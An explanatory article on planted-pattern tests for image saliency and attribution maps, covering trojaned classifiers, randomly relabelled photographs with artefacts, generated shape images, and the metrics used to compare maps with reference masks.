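# Planted patterns as a reference for testing saliency and attribution maps

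## What is a planted-pattern test, and why is one needed?

A planted-pattern test checks attribution methods against a known answer. An attribution method scores each pixel of an image by its importance to one output of a model. To test one, researchers stamp a synthetic mark, the planted pattern, onto a set of images, train a model whose output depends on that mark, and measure how far the method's scores lie from the mark. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) built such a test from the backdoor attack, a computer security technique in which an attacker trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever a small trigger appears in the image.

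### Classifiers and attribution maps

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The most widely used version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes. The classifier computes its scores using millions of learned parameters, so nobody can read the reason for an answer directly from the network. An attribution method gives each pixel a score for its importance to the answer. An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, shows these pixel scores as an image, with brighter areas where the method assigns more importance.

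*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical reason for wanting an attribution map. A hospital trains a cancer detector on X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre, and the cancer centre prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images. Most of the cancer cases carry the timestamp, so the network may learn to look for it. Someone who suspected this could compare the network's output on the same X-ray with and without the timestamp, but the map is meant to reveal artefacts that nobody suspected.

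Methods differ because "importance" has no agreed definition, and each family supplies its own.

The oldest family of methods uses gradients. The score of pixel $i$ is $\partial f_c / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the output $f_c$ for class $c$ changes with that pixel. If the model were a weighted sum of the pixels, these gradients would be the weights. Real networks are far from linear, and their gradient maps look noisy. A popular variant, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

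Integrated gradients start from a reference image $x'$, usually all black, and add up the gradients along a straight path from it to the actual image $x$:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum to the difference in output between the two images. Because of the factor in front, a black pixel scores zero when the reference is black, whatever its role.

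Class activation maps are computed from the network's internal layers. A convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, each showing where in the image a learned feature appeared. Grad-CAM, the best-known of these methods, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the grids up and sets negative values to zero. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer often has a grid of only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells. Software then stretches the combined grid to the size of the image, which is why these maps show soft blobs.

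Occlusion uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It slides a covering patch across the image and records how much the class score changes at each position. LIME, a related method, covers many random combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs.

Shapley values come from game theory. The pixels, or more often patches of pixels, are the players, and the class score is the payout. Each player's value is the change in payout when it joins the players already present, averaged over every order in which the players could join. With thousands of pixels, the exact average would take too much computation, so methods such as SHAP estimate it.

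These definitions produce different maps for the same image, and the maps cannot all be good guides to what the network used. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, computed maps by many methods for 1,000 ImageNet images and correlated them pixel by pixel. The average correlation was 48% for ResNet-50 and 22% for ConvNeXt-tiny, two common networks.

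### Why an ordinary photograph has no right answer

Choosing among attribution maps by comparing each with the truth is difficult because it requires knowing what mattered to the model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who knew this would not need an attribution method.

Many researchers have used human annotation as a substitute for knowing what the model relied on. A person outlines the bird in a photograph labelled "bird", and a map scores well if its bright region falls inside the outline. But the outline only shows where the bird is, not what the model relied on to answer "bird". Domeniconi and colleagues note that photographs of certain bird species may all have trees behind them, and a network trained on those photographs can use the trees as evidence. A correct map would then highlight the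 trees and score lower.

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a model that detects baseball bats. The model might rely on the bat itself, as one would expect, or it might have learned that a hitter and a glove in the same picture mean a bat is there. In the second case, the correct map highlights the hitter and the glove but not the bat. Both kinds of model can be accurate on test images, so high accuracy does not show which kind one has.

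Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues argue in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that comparing a map with a human outline is flawed by design. A map should depend on both the image and the model, but the comparison uses only the image and its label. Their example is guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method that became popular because it drew crisp outlines of objects. When other researchers gradually replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, the outlines stayed. People looking for birds had accepted the edges it drew, although the method was working more or less as an edge detector.

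The same confusion arises in practice when a map highlights something odd. Either the method has failed or it has correctly shown that the model relies on something odd, and we can't tell which by examining the map more closely.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

A more promising approach is to test the map against the model's output, which requires no human outline. In a deletion test, the tester ranks the pixels by their score on the map, blacks out the top few per cent, feeds the result to the model and records the probability of the original class, then repeats the process with more pixels blacked out. If the top-ranked pixels mattered to the model, the probability should fall sharply early in the test. An insertion test does the reverse, starting with a black or blurred image and restoring the top-ranked pixels first.

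A photograph with many regions blacked out is unlike anything in the model's training data, and the network's output on it can be almost anything. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* reproduces a case from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) in which a ResNet-50 labels a partly blanked-out picture of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", which the pattern of blank squares does resemble. The network gave wrong classes whether the missing regions were the most important, the least important or random ones. So a falling probability may mean that the map found the right pixels, or only that the blanked-out regions disrupted the network's output.

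Hooker and colleagues measured how large this confusion can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with a constant value. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% on clean images to 0.5%, but new networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information a network needs to classify the pictures was still in the remaining tenth of the pixels, and the original network failed because it had not been trained on images altered in this way.

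This result suggested a fix, which Hooker and colleagues called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The method deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how far accuracy drops. Because the new network is trained on damaged images, the damaged test images are no longer unlike its training data. Hooker and colleagues showed the benefit on artificial data in which each example had 16 numbers and only four carried information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, with the twelve useless numbers first. Without retraining, accuracy began to fall while only useless numbers were being removed, which made the ranking look decent. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve were gone.

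Retraining breaks the link to the model being explained, because the map describes one network and the accuracy is measured on another. Zhou and colleagues give the simplest case, in which a model relies only on feature $x_1$, and a correct map identifies it, but the data contain a second feature, $x_2$, that predicts the label just as well. If $x_1$ is deleted, the retrained model uses $x_2$ with no loss of accuracy, and the test rejects the correct map. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and address it by deleting features at several levels and looking for the point where the last redundant feature is removed. That helps with the redundancy, but the test still compares different networks. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that retraining measures which inputs matter to accuracy over a whole dataset, whereas an attribution map concerns a single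 prediction.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation (Hooker and colleagues produced 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each), and the new network can learn from the shape of the deleted regions. If a method deletes birds neatly, for example, the network can learn to recognise the bird-shaped gaps. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes filling each gap with a noisy blend of the neighbouring pixels, which makes it hard for a network to tell which pixels are missing. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this made the results with and without retraining similar enough that the paper drops the retraining step.

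Deletion would still have one flaw even if the deleted region were filled in perfectly. Suppose a model outputs "bicycle" when it detects either of two wheels. Removing either wheel alone doesn't change the model's output, so the test would rate each wheel as useless. Zhou and colleagues describe this as the failure of deletion on an OR function.

Unsurprisingly, such tests disagree about SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues found that its original form did worse than a single unaveraged map. Nieradzik and colleagues, who changed pixels very slightly instead of deleting them, ranked SmoothGrad best of 16 methods. The two groups also used different networks and datasets, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but a practitioner still cannot tell from them whether to use SmoothGrad.

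### The test in four steps

Instead of relying on these indirect measures, a tester can plant a pattern at a chosen position and compare the map with that position. A photograph of a harvester in a hay field, from Lin and colleagues, shows how the test works.

1. Stamp the pattern. The tester puts a yellow square in the bottom right corner of the photograph. In symbols, the stamped image is $x' = (1 - M)\cdot x + M\cdot\Delta$, where $\Delta$ holds the colours of the pattern and $M$ is a mask. For an opaque stamp, $M$ is 1 on the pixels of the square and 0 everywhere else. This binary image is the reference mask, and it will serve as the right answer.

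2. Train a model that depends on it. The training set contains ordinary pictures with their true labels and stamped pictures that all carry one false label, here "tench", a freshwater fish. The result is a trojaned model. It answers "harvester" for the clean photograph and "tench" for the stamped one. (Other designs give the model other reasons to use the mark.)

3. Compute the maps. Each attribution method receives the trojaned model, the stamped photograph and the class "tench", and returns its scores. There is no fish in the picture, and the only thing that changed between the two answers is the square.

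4. Compare each map with the reference mask, by a measure of distance or overlap. A good map is bright on the square and dark elsewhere. The map that Lin and colleagues show for this photograph is bright on the hay. On the clean photograph, the map had correctly picked out the harvester, so a viewer who checked only that one would have had no cause for concern.

The pattern can be something other than an attacker's trigger. Domeniconi and colleagues lay coloured circles, squares and triangles over crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books and train networks to name the shape. *Feature salience* (2026) uses a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs.

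Unlike deletion, a planted-pattern test explains images of a kind the model has already seen, because stamped images were part of its training. The test also uses the same model throughout, which retraining does not. The drawback is that the tester is studying a model built for the test. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), which uses implanted trojans to benchmark a wider range of interpretability tools, treats success on this benchmark as only one piece of evidence about a tool.

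The tester knows where the square is, but not yet which pixels the model uses. Without a further argument, the reference mask is open to the same complaint as the outline of the bird. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object to the test of Lin and colleagues because nothing in it guarantees that the change in the prediction comes from the trigger alone. If a test meets two requirements, the position of the pattern does show which pixels the model relies on.

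Uniqueness requires that only the planted pattern in the image can trigger the model's response to it. If the harvester photograph also contained a yellow road sign that triggered the same response in the trojaned model, an accurate map would highlight both the sign and the planted square. The reference mask is 0 on the sign, so the accurate map would lose points there, and a worse map that missed the sign would score higher.

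Minimality requires that no proper part of the planted pattern is a sufficient set, meaning a set of pixels that still produces the model's answer when only those pixels are kept. If the pattern is a yellow square of 20 by 20 pixels but the model has learned to answer "tench" from the square's top row, an accurate map marks only those 20 pixels. Compared with the 400-pixel reference mask, that map appears to miss 380 pixels, and a method that marks the whole square scores higher even though the model ignores most of it.

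## How is a pattern planted so that the model relies on it?

Adding a mark to every picture of one class does not guarantee that a model will use it, since the rest of the picture may predict the label just as well. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier benchmark from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), which placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched their class perfectly. The benchmark counted a map as correct if it highlighted only the background, because a model trained on these pictures was accurate on the background alone. But a model that Zhou's group trained on the same data was also highly accurate on the animal alone, so accuracy was not a reason to treat the background, rather than the animal, as the correct answer.

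To avoid this problem, testers can make the rest of the photograph useless for predicting the label, train the model to switch its answer when the pattern appears, or generate whole images from scratch so that they know the position of every relevant pixel.

### Photographs with random labels

Zhou and colleagues start with photographs of two classes, such as two species of tern, and change both the labels and the pictures.

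1. Reassign the labels. Each photograph keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the other one. At $r = 0.5$ the label is a coin toss, and nothing in the photograph predicts it.

2. Change the pictures to match the new labels. The tester might put a watermark on every photograph whose new label is "positive" and leave the "negative" ones alone. The general name for such a change is a manipulation, since it can also be a blur or a shift in colour.

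3. Record which pixels the manipulation can change. These pixels form its effective region, which serves as the reference mask.

4. Train a network on the new pictures and labels, then measure its accuracy on test photographs that went through the same changes.

When different classes get different manipulations, the reference mask has to be the union of all their effective regions. Suppose positive photographs have a watermark along the top edge and negative ones have it along the bottom. A model can classify a photograph as negative because the top edge has no watermark, and an accurate map for that model highlights the empty top edge. With a reference mask covering only the bottom edge, that map would be scored as wrong. Similarly, when only one class has a watermark, the correct region on an unmarked photograph is where the watermark would have been.

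### What high accuracy proves

Suppose $r = 0.5$ and a model scores 95% on the test photographs. A model that used only the original content would have an expected accuracy of 50%, however well it could tell terns apart, because the coin tosses did not depend on the birds. Only the manipulation carries information about the new labels, so the model must be using it to score 95%.

For other values of $r$, a model that uses only the content can reach an accuracy of at most $p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.8$, a perfect bird classifier would agree with 80% of the new labels, so only a score above 80% shows that the model uses the manipulation. With more than two classes, this maximum is the largest probability in the relabelling table.

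A model could also beat the ceiling by luck. If it ignores the manipulation, its chance of getting at least a fraction $p$ of $N$ test images right is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

With 200 test photographs and random labels, a model scores 60% or more by chance about 3 times in 1,000. The probability of scoring 95% or more is about $10^{-44}$.

The same reasoning limits how often the model can ignore the manipulation. When it does, it is right half the time. If it ignores the manipulation on a share $s$ of all photographs, its expected accuracy is at most $1 - s/2$. A model with an expected accuracy of 95% therefore ignores the manipulation on at most 10% of photographs.

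### Artefacts on bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues used this construction to test five attribution methods in a 2021 study that appeared at a conference in 2022. To find a hard task, they trained a ResNet-34, a common convolutional network, on an existing set of bird photographs and picked the four pairs of species it confused most. They then collected 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr and kept 100 of them for testing. The networks used in the tests were also ResNet-34s, trained from random weights.

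The five manipulations imitate accidents that might happen while someone is collecting a dataset. Each has a setting for how visible it is.

| Manipulation | What it changes | Range of visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Everything outside a central circle | Blur with a standard deviation of 2 to 10 pixels |
| Dimming | A central disc, darkest in the middle | Brightness lowered by 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
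| Hue shift | The colours in a stripe | Hue moved by 0.05 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Noise | Random pixels in a stripe | 2% to 10% of the pixels replaced |
| Watermark | "IMG" and four random digits, somewhere inside a rectangle | Text 7 to 15 pixels high |

The score for a map is the share of its total attribution that falls inside the effective region $F$:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

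Here $s_i$ is the map's score for pixel $i$, and the lower sum runs over the whole image. A map of random numbers would have a share of about 40% if the region covered 40% of the image, so the share means little without the size of the region.

In the main experiment, the group trained 100 networks with random labels, each on a random pair of similar species and a random manipulation. Seventy per cent of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For those networks, a correct map should put nearly all its attribution inside the region. None of the five methods tested (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) did so consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its attribution inside the region where the region covered 40% of the image, but its performance depended heavily on the type of manipulation.

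The methods often found a watermark more easily than the absence of one. The paper suggests that the network detects the watermark where it is present and otherwise predicts "negative" by default, which leaves little in an unmarked picture for a map to highlight. Methods such as LIME have a further difficulty because they work by covering parts of the picture, which can hide a watermark but not create one. A user checking why a model predicted "negative" could therefore get a misleading map even from a method that performs well on positives.

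The maps also did not reliably reflect the network's progress during training. As accuracy rises from 50% towards 100%, the network must be relying more on the manipulation, so the share inside the region should rise too. It rose clearly for SHAP on watermarks, but the trend was weak or noisy for other combinations of method and manipulation.

The group trained 100 more networks to test whether the methods do better on more visible manipulations. The networks were trained in sets of five, with the type and region fixed within each set and only the visibility varied. SHAP again improved on larger watermarks, but no other combination showed a consistent trend. Methods that worked only on obvious artefacts would be of limited use anyway, since people can find those without help.

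A last experiment raised $r$ in steps from 0.5 to 1, so that the birds became useful again. The manipulation then has no single correct share, but Shapley values give a lower limit. The calculation treats the region and the rest of the image as two players and scores each combination by the accuracy a perfect model could reach with it. Accuracy is 0.5 with neither player, 1 with the region alone or with both, and at most $r$ with the rest alone. The region therefore adds 0.5 if it joins first and at least $1 - r$ if it joins second. Averaging these and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives the region a share of at least $1.5 - r$, which falls from 100% at $r = 0.5$ to 50% at $r = 1$.

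SHAP followed this pattern on watermarks, and gradients did so only for pictures that carried the watermark. On the other manipulations, even SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did not follow the pattern. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than the main experiment, because SHAP divides up the model's output for one picture, while the limit comes from dividing up accuracy over the whole dataset, and the two divisions can differ.

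Later work mostly supports these doubts. Yang and colleagues similarly found that more visible triggers did not lead to better localisation in trojaned models. They suggest that a clear trigger is so easy to learn that training need not finely adjust the network's weights. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found that the explanations they tried were ineffective when the user does not know what artefact to look for, especially if the artefact is hard to see, such as a blurred background. They also found the opposite error, in which attribution methods pointed to an artefact that the model did not use. The main bird experiment could not have revealed this error because it covered only networks that did use the manipulation.

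*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown artefacts. But *Feature salience* found that watermarks attract attribution whether or not they predict the class. SHAP might therefore have done well on watermarks partly because the text has sharp edges, and not only because the network uses it.

### Trojaned models

In a trojaned model, ordinary photographs keep their true labels, so the content still matters and the accuracy argument does not apply. The evidence that the model relies on the trigger comes from comparing its predictions for the same photograph with and without the trigger, as with the harvester and the yellow square. The tester can make this comparison for each photograph, whereas the accuracy argument concerns the test set as a whole.

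The tester usually plants the trigger by training a working classifier further on the mix of clean and stamped pictures. Lin and colleagues check the result using the misclassification rate, which is the share of stamped test pictures that get the false label, and classification accuracy, which is the share of clean test pictures that get the true one. Both are necessary, since a network that labelled every picture "tench" would have a perfect misclassification rate.

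The stamp can be partly transparent. Yang and colleagues blend a watermark into the photograph by giving the stamping mask a value $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 under the watermark, where 1 is opaque. Their main comparison uses $\alpha = 0.5$, so the photograph shows through and the watermark overlaps with different content in each picture. They argue that this variety, together with success rates of up to 100%, shows that the trigger alone changes the answer. The proportion of stamped pictures in the training set had only a limited effect on how well the maps located the trigger.

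A stamped photograph still contains a harvester, and the harvester's pixels still affect the score for "harvester", so the tester must apply each method to the score for "tench". Because the model also has to recognise real tench, a fish-like shape elsewhere in the photograph could raise that score too, and a map that highlighted it would be correct. This problem does not arise with random labels, because "positive" has no meaning apart from the manipulation.

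### Images generated from scratch

A tester who generates the whole image knows where everything in it is. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, wrote a program that draws simple cartoon cells in ten classes. Three classes are round cells that are plain, contain a bar or contain a plus sign. Three are rectangular cells with different border colours, three are round cells with one, three or eight tails, and the last has no cell. Because the program draws each cell part by part, it can also produce an exact mask. The mask is 0.9 on the parts that distinguish the class, 0.4 on the rest of the cell and 0 on the background.

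They trained three kinds of network on 6,400 of these images and reached average accuracies of 95.1% to 98.6%. They then compared the maps from eight attribution methods with the masks. Most maps missed a large part of the marked area. Many traced only the edges of the cell and left its body blank, although the mask gives the body a value of 0.4.

It is unclear whether the methods or the masks were at fault. A network can recognise a cell with a red border from a few red pixels, without using the cell's body. If the network did that, the map was correct to leave the body blank, and the mask included an area the network didn't use. Tjoa and Guan concede that they chose the distinguishing parts by human judgment and that there may be no unique way to define them. So the masks mark exactly where the program drew each part, but they don't establish which parts the network uses.

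Domeniconi and colleagues rely more directly on accuracy. They lay three kinds of shape over *Where's Waldo?* pages, each either filled or empty, which makes six classes. The shapes' colours, sizes, angles and positions are random. All six classes draw their backgrounds from the same distribution, and the test backgrounds were not in the training set. The networks reach about 99% accuracy, where guessing would give about 17%, so the networks must be using the shapes. But the empty shapes raise a difficulty like that of the missing watermark. To tell an empty circle from a filled one, a network has to respond to what is inside the outline, which for an empty circle is only background. If the mask covers just the outline, an accurate map could lose points for highlighting the interior.

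Some generators also specify how much each shape should matter. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, made 50,000 training images with up to two circles, two squares and two crosses in each. In one version, the label is a number calculated from the counts of the three shapes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$y = 0.55\,g_1 + 0.27\,g_2 + 0.18\,g_3$$

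They reason that a network which predicts $y$ correctly must have learned these weights, so the weights are the right attribution for the shapes.

To check this, they used a modified version of LIME that can try every combination of hidden and visible shapes (at most 64). They first applied it to the formula itself, where the weights are certain, to address the apparent circularity of using an attribution method to check a reference for judging attribution methods. On a distance scale where 0 is a perfect match, the result was 0.047 from the reference. For the trained network it was 0.073, compared with 0.872 when LIME used the smallest number of combinations. This is good evidence that the network gives roughly the intended weight to each shape. It does not show which pixels of a cross the network needs, because LIME only hid or showed whole shapes.

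Knowing the formula may not settle the attribution for a particular image. In another version of the dataset, the label is 1 if $g_1 - 0.5\,g_2 \geq 0$ and 0 otherwise. An image with two of the first shape and none of the second has the label 1, but so does an empty image, since $0 \geq 0$. Removing the two shapes therefore doesn't change the label, even though the reference gives them a positive weight. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found that LIME agreed least with their reference on images where hiding every shape left the formula's output unchanged.

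### Which part of the pattern the model uses

The accuracy argument shows that a model uses the manipulation, but not which part of it. The watermark on the bird photographs has the letters "IMG" in white and four random digits in black. A network could get every label right by detecting the white letters, the black digits, just the letter "M" or any small text. The correct map would be different in each case, even though the accuracy would be the same. The noise manipulation is even more ambiguous, because a few odd-coloured pixels anywhere in the stripe may be enough to predict the label.

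The effective region is the whole rectangle in which the watermark can appear, including pixels that the text does not touch in a given photograph. If a network uses only the letters, a map that marks only the digits still scores 100%, and so does a map that spreads its attribution evenly over the rectangle. A high share inside the region is therefore weak evidence that a map is correct. The low shares that Zhou and colleagues report are more informative, because such a large region could only have raised them.

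The untouched centre of the picture may be an exception. It is outside the effective region and carries no information about the label by itself. But some photographs are slightly out of focus to begin with, so a network may detect the added blur more reliably by comparing the outer part of the picture with the centre. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor, and an accurate map might have to include it.

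Comparing a trojaned model's behavior with and without the whole trigger also doesn't show which part of the trigger the model relies on. To find out, the tester has to change parts of the pattern separately, or set the network's weights by hand and so know its rule in advance.

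## How is the distance between a map and the pattern measured?

The last step of a planted-pattern test reduces two grids of numbers, the attribution map and the reference mask, to a single score. Testers use several measures, and two of them can rank the same pair of maps in opposite orders. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, 2022) explains that tests on ordinary photographs usually check how well the attribution matches a box around an object or a cell of an image grid. A planted pattern provides an exact mask to use instead of the box.

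In the formulas below, $s_i$ is the map's score for pixel $i$ and $m_i$ is the reference mask's value there, either 0 or 1. $M$ is the set of pixels where the mask is 1, $|M|$ is the number of pixels in it, and $N$ is the number of pixels in the whole image.

### A small example

Suppose an 8-by-8-pixel image has a 2-by-2 pattern in the centre, so that $N = 64$ and $|M| = 4$, and the model relies on all four pattern pixels and nothing else. The mask is then the correct map. Five maps show how the measures differ.

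- The blank map is 0 everywhere.
- The hazy map is 1 on the pattern and 0.1 on each of the other 60 pixels.
- The one-pixel map is 1 on a single pixel of the pattern and 0 elsewhere.
- The near miss is 1 on a 2-by-2 block that touches the right side of the pattern, and 0 elsewhere.
- The far miss is 1 on a 2-by-2 block in the bottom right corner, and 0 elsewhere.

Someone who wanted to know what the model was using would probably pick the hazy map, since it shows the whole pattern clearly against a faint background. Only two of the five measures in this table give it the best score.

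| Map | Mean L1 distance (lower is better) | Overlap of the 4 brightest pixels | Intersection over union at threshold 0.5 | Share inside the mask | Earth mover's distance in pixels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.0625 | 0.06 on average | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Hazy | 0.094 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.54 |
| One-pixel | 0.047 | 0.29 on average | 0.25 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Near miss | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
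| Far miss | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.24 |

### Mean L1 distance

The simplest measure subtracts the mask from the map, pixel by pixel, and averages the size of the differences:

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |s_i - m_i|$$

The blank map is wrong by 1 on the four pixels of the pattern and right everywhere else, so its distance is 4/64 = 0.0625. The hazy map is right on the pattern and wrong by 0.1 on the other 60 pixels, so its distance is 6/64 = 0.094. The blank map therefore has the smaller distance, although it contains no information about the model.

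This happens because the background is so much larger than the pattern. If no score is above 1, the total error splits into three terms:

$$N \cdot L_1 = |M| - \sum_{i \in M} s_i + \sum_{i \notin M} |s_i|$$

The first term is the blank map's total error. A map has a lower error than the blank map only if its scores inside the pattern add up to more than the absolute values of its scores outside. For a map without negative scores, this means more than half of the attribution must lie on the pattern. The hazy map's scores add up to 4 inside and 6 outside. Its average score is ten times higher on the pattern than off it, but on this image it would have to be more than 15 times higher to improve on the blank map.

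L1 distance does not depend on where an error is. The near miss and the far miss both have a distance of 8/64. Both are farther from the pattern than the blank map is, because L1 counts a misplaced bright pixel twice, once where it is and once where it should have been.

### Overlap with the brightest pixels

Another approach is to keep only the brightest pixels and count how many fall on the pattern. If $T_p$ is the set of the $p$ highest-scoring pixels and $p = |M|$, the overlap is

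$$O_p = \frac{|T_p \cap M|}{p}$$

The hazy map gets a perfect 1, and would even if the haze were 0.9 instead of 0.1, because only the order of the scores matters. Faint noise therefore doesn't lower the result, but noise that would make the map hard to read can also go undetected.

The overlap score depends on how ties are broken. In the one-pixel map, one pixel is the brightest, and the remaining three places have to be filled from 63 pixels that all score zero. Choosing them at random gives an average overlap of 0.29. Software that breaks ties by position, such as from the top left, would give a score that varies with the pattern's location.

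Intersection over union starts from a threshold $t$ instead of a fixed number of pixels. If $A_t$ is the set of pixels with a score of at least $t$, then

$$\text{IoU}_t = \frac{|A_t \cap M|}{|A_t \cup M|}$$

This measure penalises a map both for missing pattern pixels and for marking background pixels. In an undergraduate thesis, Rattenberry (2024) used it to compare five class activation methods on medical images with planted perturbations, and found that Full-Grad located the perturbations best.

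The weakness of intersection over union is that it depends on the threshold. The hazy map scores 1 at a threshold of 0.5 but only 4/64 at 0.05, because every pixel in the image then counts as marked. Choosing the threshold so that exactly $|M|$ pixels pass removes this problem, but the score then equals $O_p / (2 - O_p)$, which ranks maps of one image in the same order as the overlap.

A tester can also try every threshold and combine the results by taking the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of pattern pixels marked against the share of background pixels marked. The area equals the chance that a random pattern pixel scores higher than a random background pixel, with ties counting half. The hazy map gets 1 and the blank map 0.5. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, compared this measure with seven others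 for a related task, predicting where people look in a picture. They found that the area is mostly unaffected by faint errors, as the hazy map's perfect score suggests.

### Share of attribution inside the mask

Zhou and colleagues used this score for their bird photographs. Here it is computed from absolute values, with the mask in place of the effective region. Haze lowers the score sharply, and the hazy map gets only 40%. Omissions don't lower it, so the one-pixel map gets 100% even though it leaves out three quarters of the pattern. For a blank map the share is zero divided by zero, so the tester has to decide what score to record.

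Histogram intersection repairs the blindness to omissions. It divides the map and the mask by their totals, so that each adds up to 1, and then sums the smaller of the two values at every pixel:

$$\text{SIM} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min(\hat{s}_i, \hat{m}_i)$$

The hats mark the values after division. The hazy map still scores 0.40. The one-pixel map drops from 1 to 0.25, below the hazy map, because the mask has only a quarter of its total at that pixel.

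### Earth mover's distance

None of these measures separates the near miss from the far miss. Earth mover's distance does, by treating the map as a heap of earth and asking how much work it takes to move the earth into the shape of the mask. After both have been divided by their totals, the distance is

$$\text{EMD} = \min_{f_{ij} \geq 0} \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\, d_{ij} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j f_{ij} = \hat{s}_i \ \text{ and } \ \sum_i f_{ij} = \hat{m}_j$$

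Here $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. All the earth in the near miss has to move two pixels to the left, so its distance is 2. In the far miss it has to move three pixels up and three to the left, which is 4.24 pixels in a straight line. The hazy map has 60% of its earth outside the pattern, at an average distance of about 2.6 pixels, so its distance is 1.54.

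Partial credit for near misses is useful for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose coarse grids can shift a bright region slightly. But the measure can also give credit to a map that marks only the empty space between parts of the pattern. Suppose the pattern consists of two equal marks 100 pixels apart. A map that marks one of them exactly must move half its earth 100 pixels, for a distance of 50. A map that marks only the spot halfway between them must move all its earth 50 pixels, for the same distance. Bylinskii and colleagues note that with more than two places to find, the measure favours a map that marks the middle over one that marks some of the places correctly. The measure also takes much more computation, because the best way to move the earth depends on the whole image.

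Their experiments show how differently the measures penalize omissions. They took maps of where people had looked, set a random 75% of the above-average pixels to zero, and expressed each loss of score as a share of the gap between the best achievable score and chance. The loss was 17% for earth mover's distance, 50% for correlation, 60% for the area under the ROC curve and 82% for histogram intersection. It was small for earth mover's distance because the surviving pixels were close to the deleted ones. Earth mover's distance should also give a small penalty to a gradient map that covers a pattern with scattered specks, but the percentages would differ because eye-tracking maps are smooth and reference masks have hard edges.

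The choice of distance measure also affects how real attribution methods rank. In *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) applied 13 methods to networks that count shapes on textured backgrounds, using the kind of generated images and weighted references described earlier. They scored each map by earth mover's distance and by histogram intersection. In the first experiment, where the background was a fixed pattern of stripes, Grad-CAM ranked sixth on earth mover's distance and second on histogram intersection, while guided backpropagation ranked first and seventh. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the difference to faint noise in areas that should be empty, which greatly worsens the histogram intersection score but has little effect on earth mover's distance. The best method scored only 0.099 on histogram intersection, where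 a perfect map would score 1.

When the backgrounds came from a pool of 5,640 textures, the same five methods were the top five on both measures, and guided backpropagation was first on both. The group recommends trusting only a method that does well on both measures. That is sensible, but the two measures could still share an error. Guided backpropagation is the method that still produced outlines after researchers randomised a network's weights, and a method that traces the edges of shapes will put much of its attribution close to where these references put theirs.

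### Rescaling and signs

Attribution methods give scores in different units. A gradient might be 0.0001, while an occlusion score is a change in the class score and could be 5 or −5. To compute the L1 distance to a mask of zeros and ones, a tester first has to bring the scores into a similar range, and the rescaling method can determine the result.

Multiplying the hazy map by a constant $c$ between 0 and 1 changes its total error to $4 + 2c$. The error falls as the map gets fainter, but it stays above the blank map's error of 4 until $c$ reaches 0. Subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the range instead removes the haze and turns the map into an exact copy of the mask, which brings its distance to 0.

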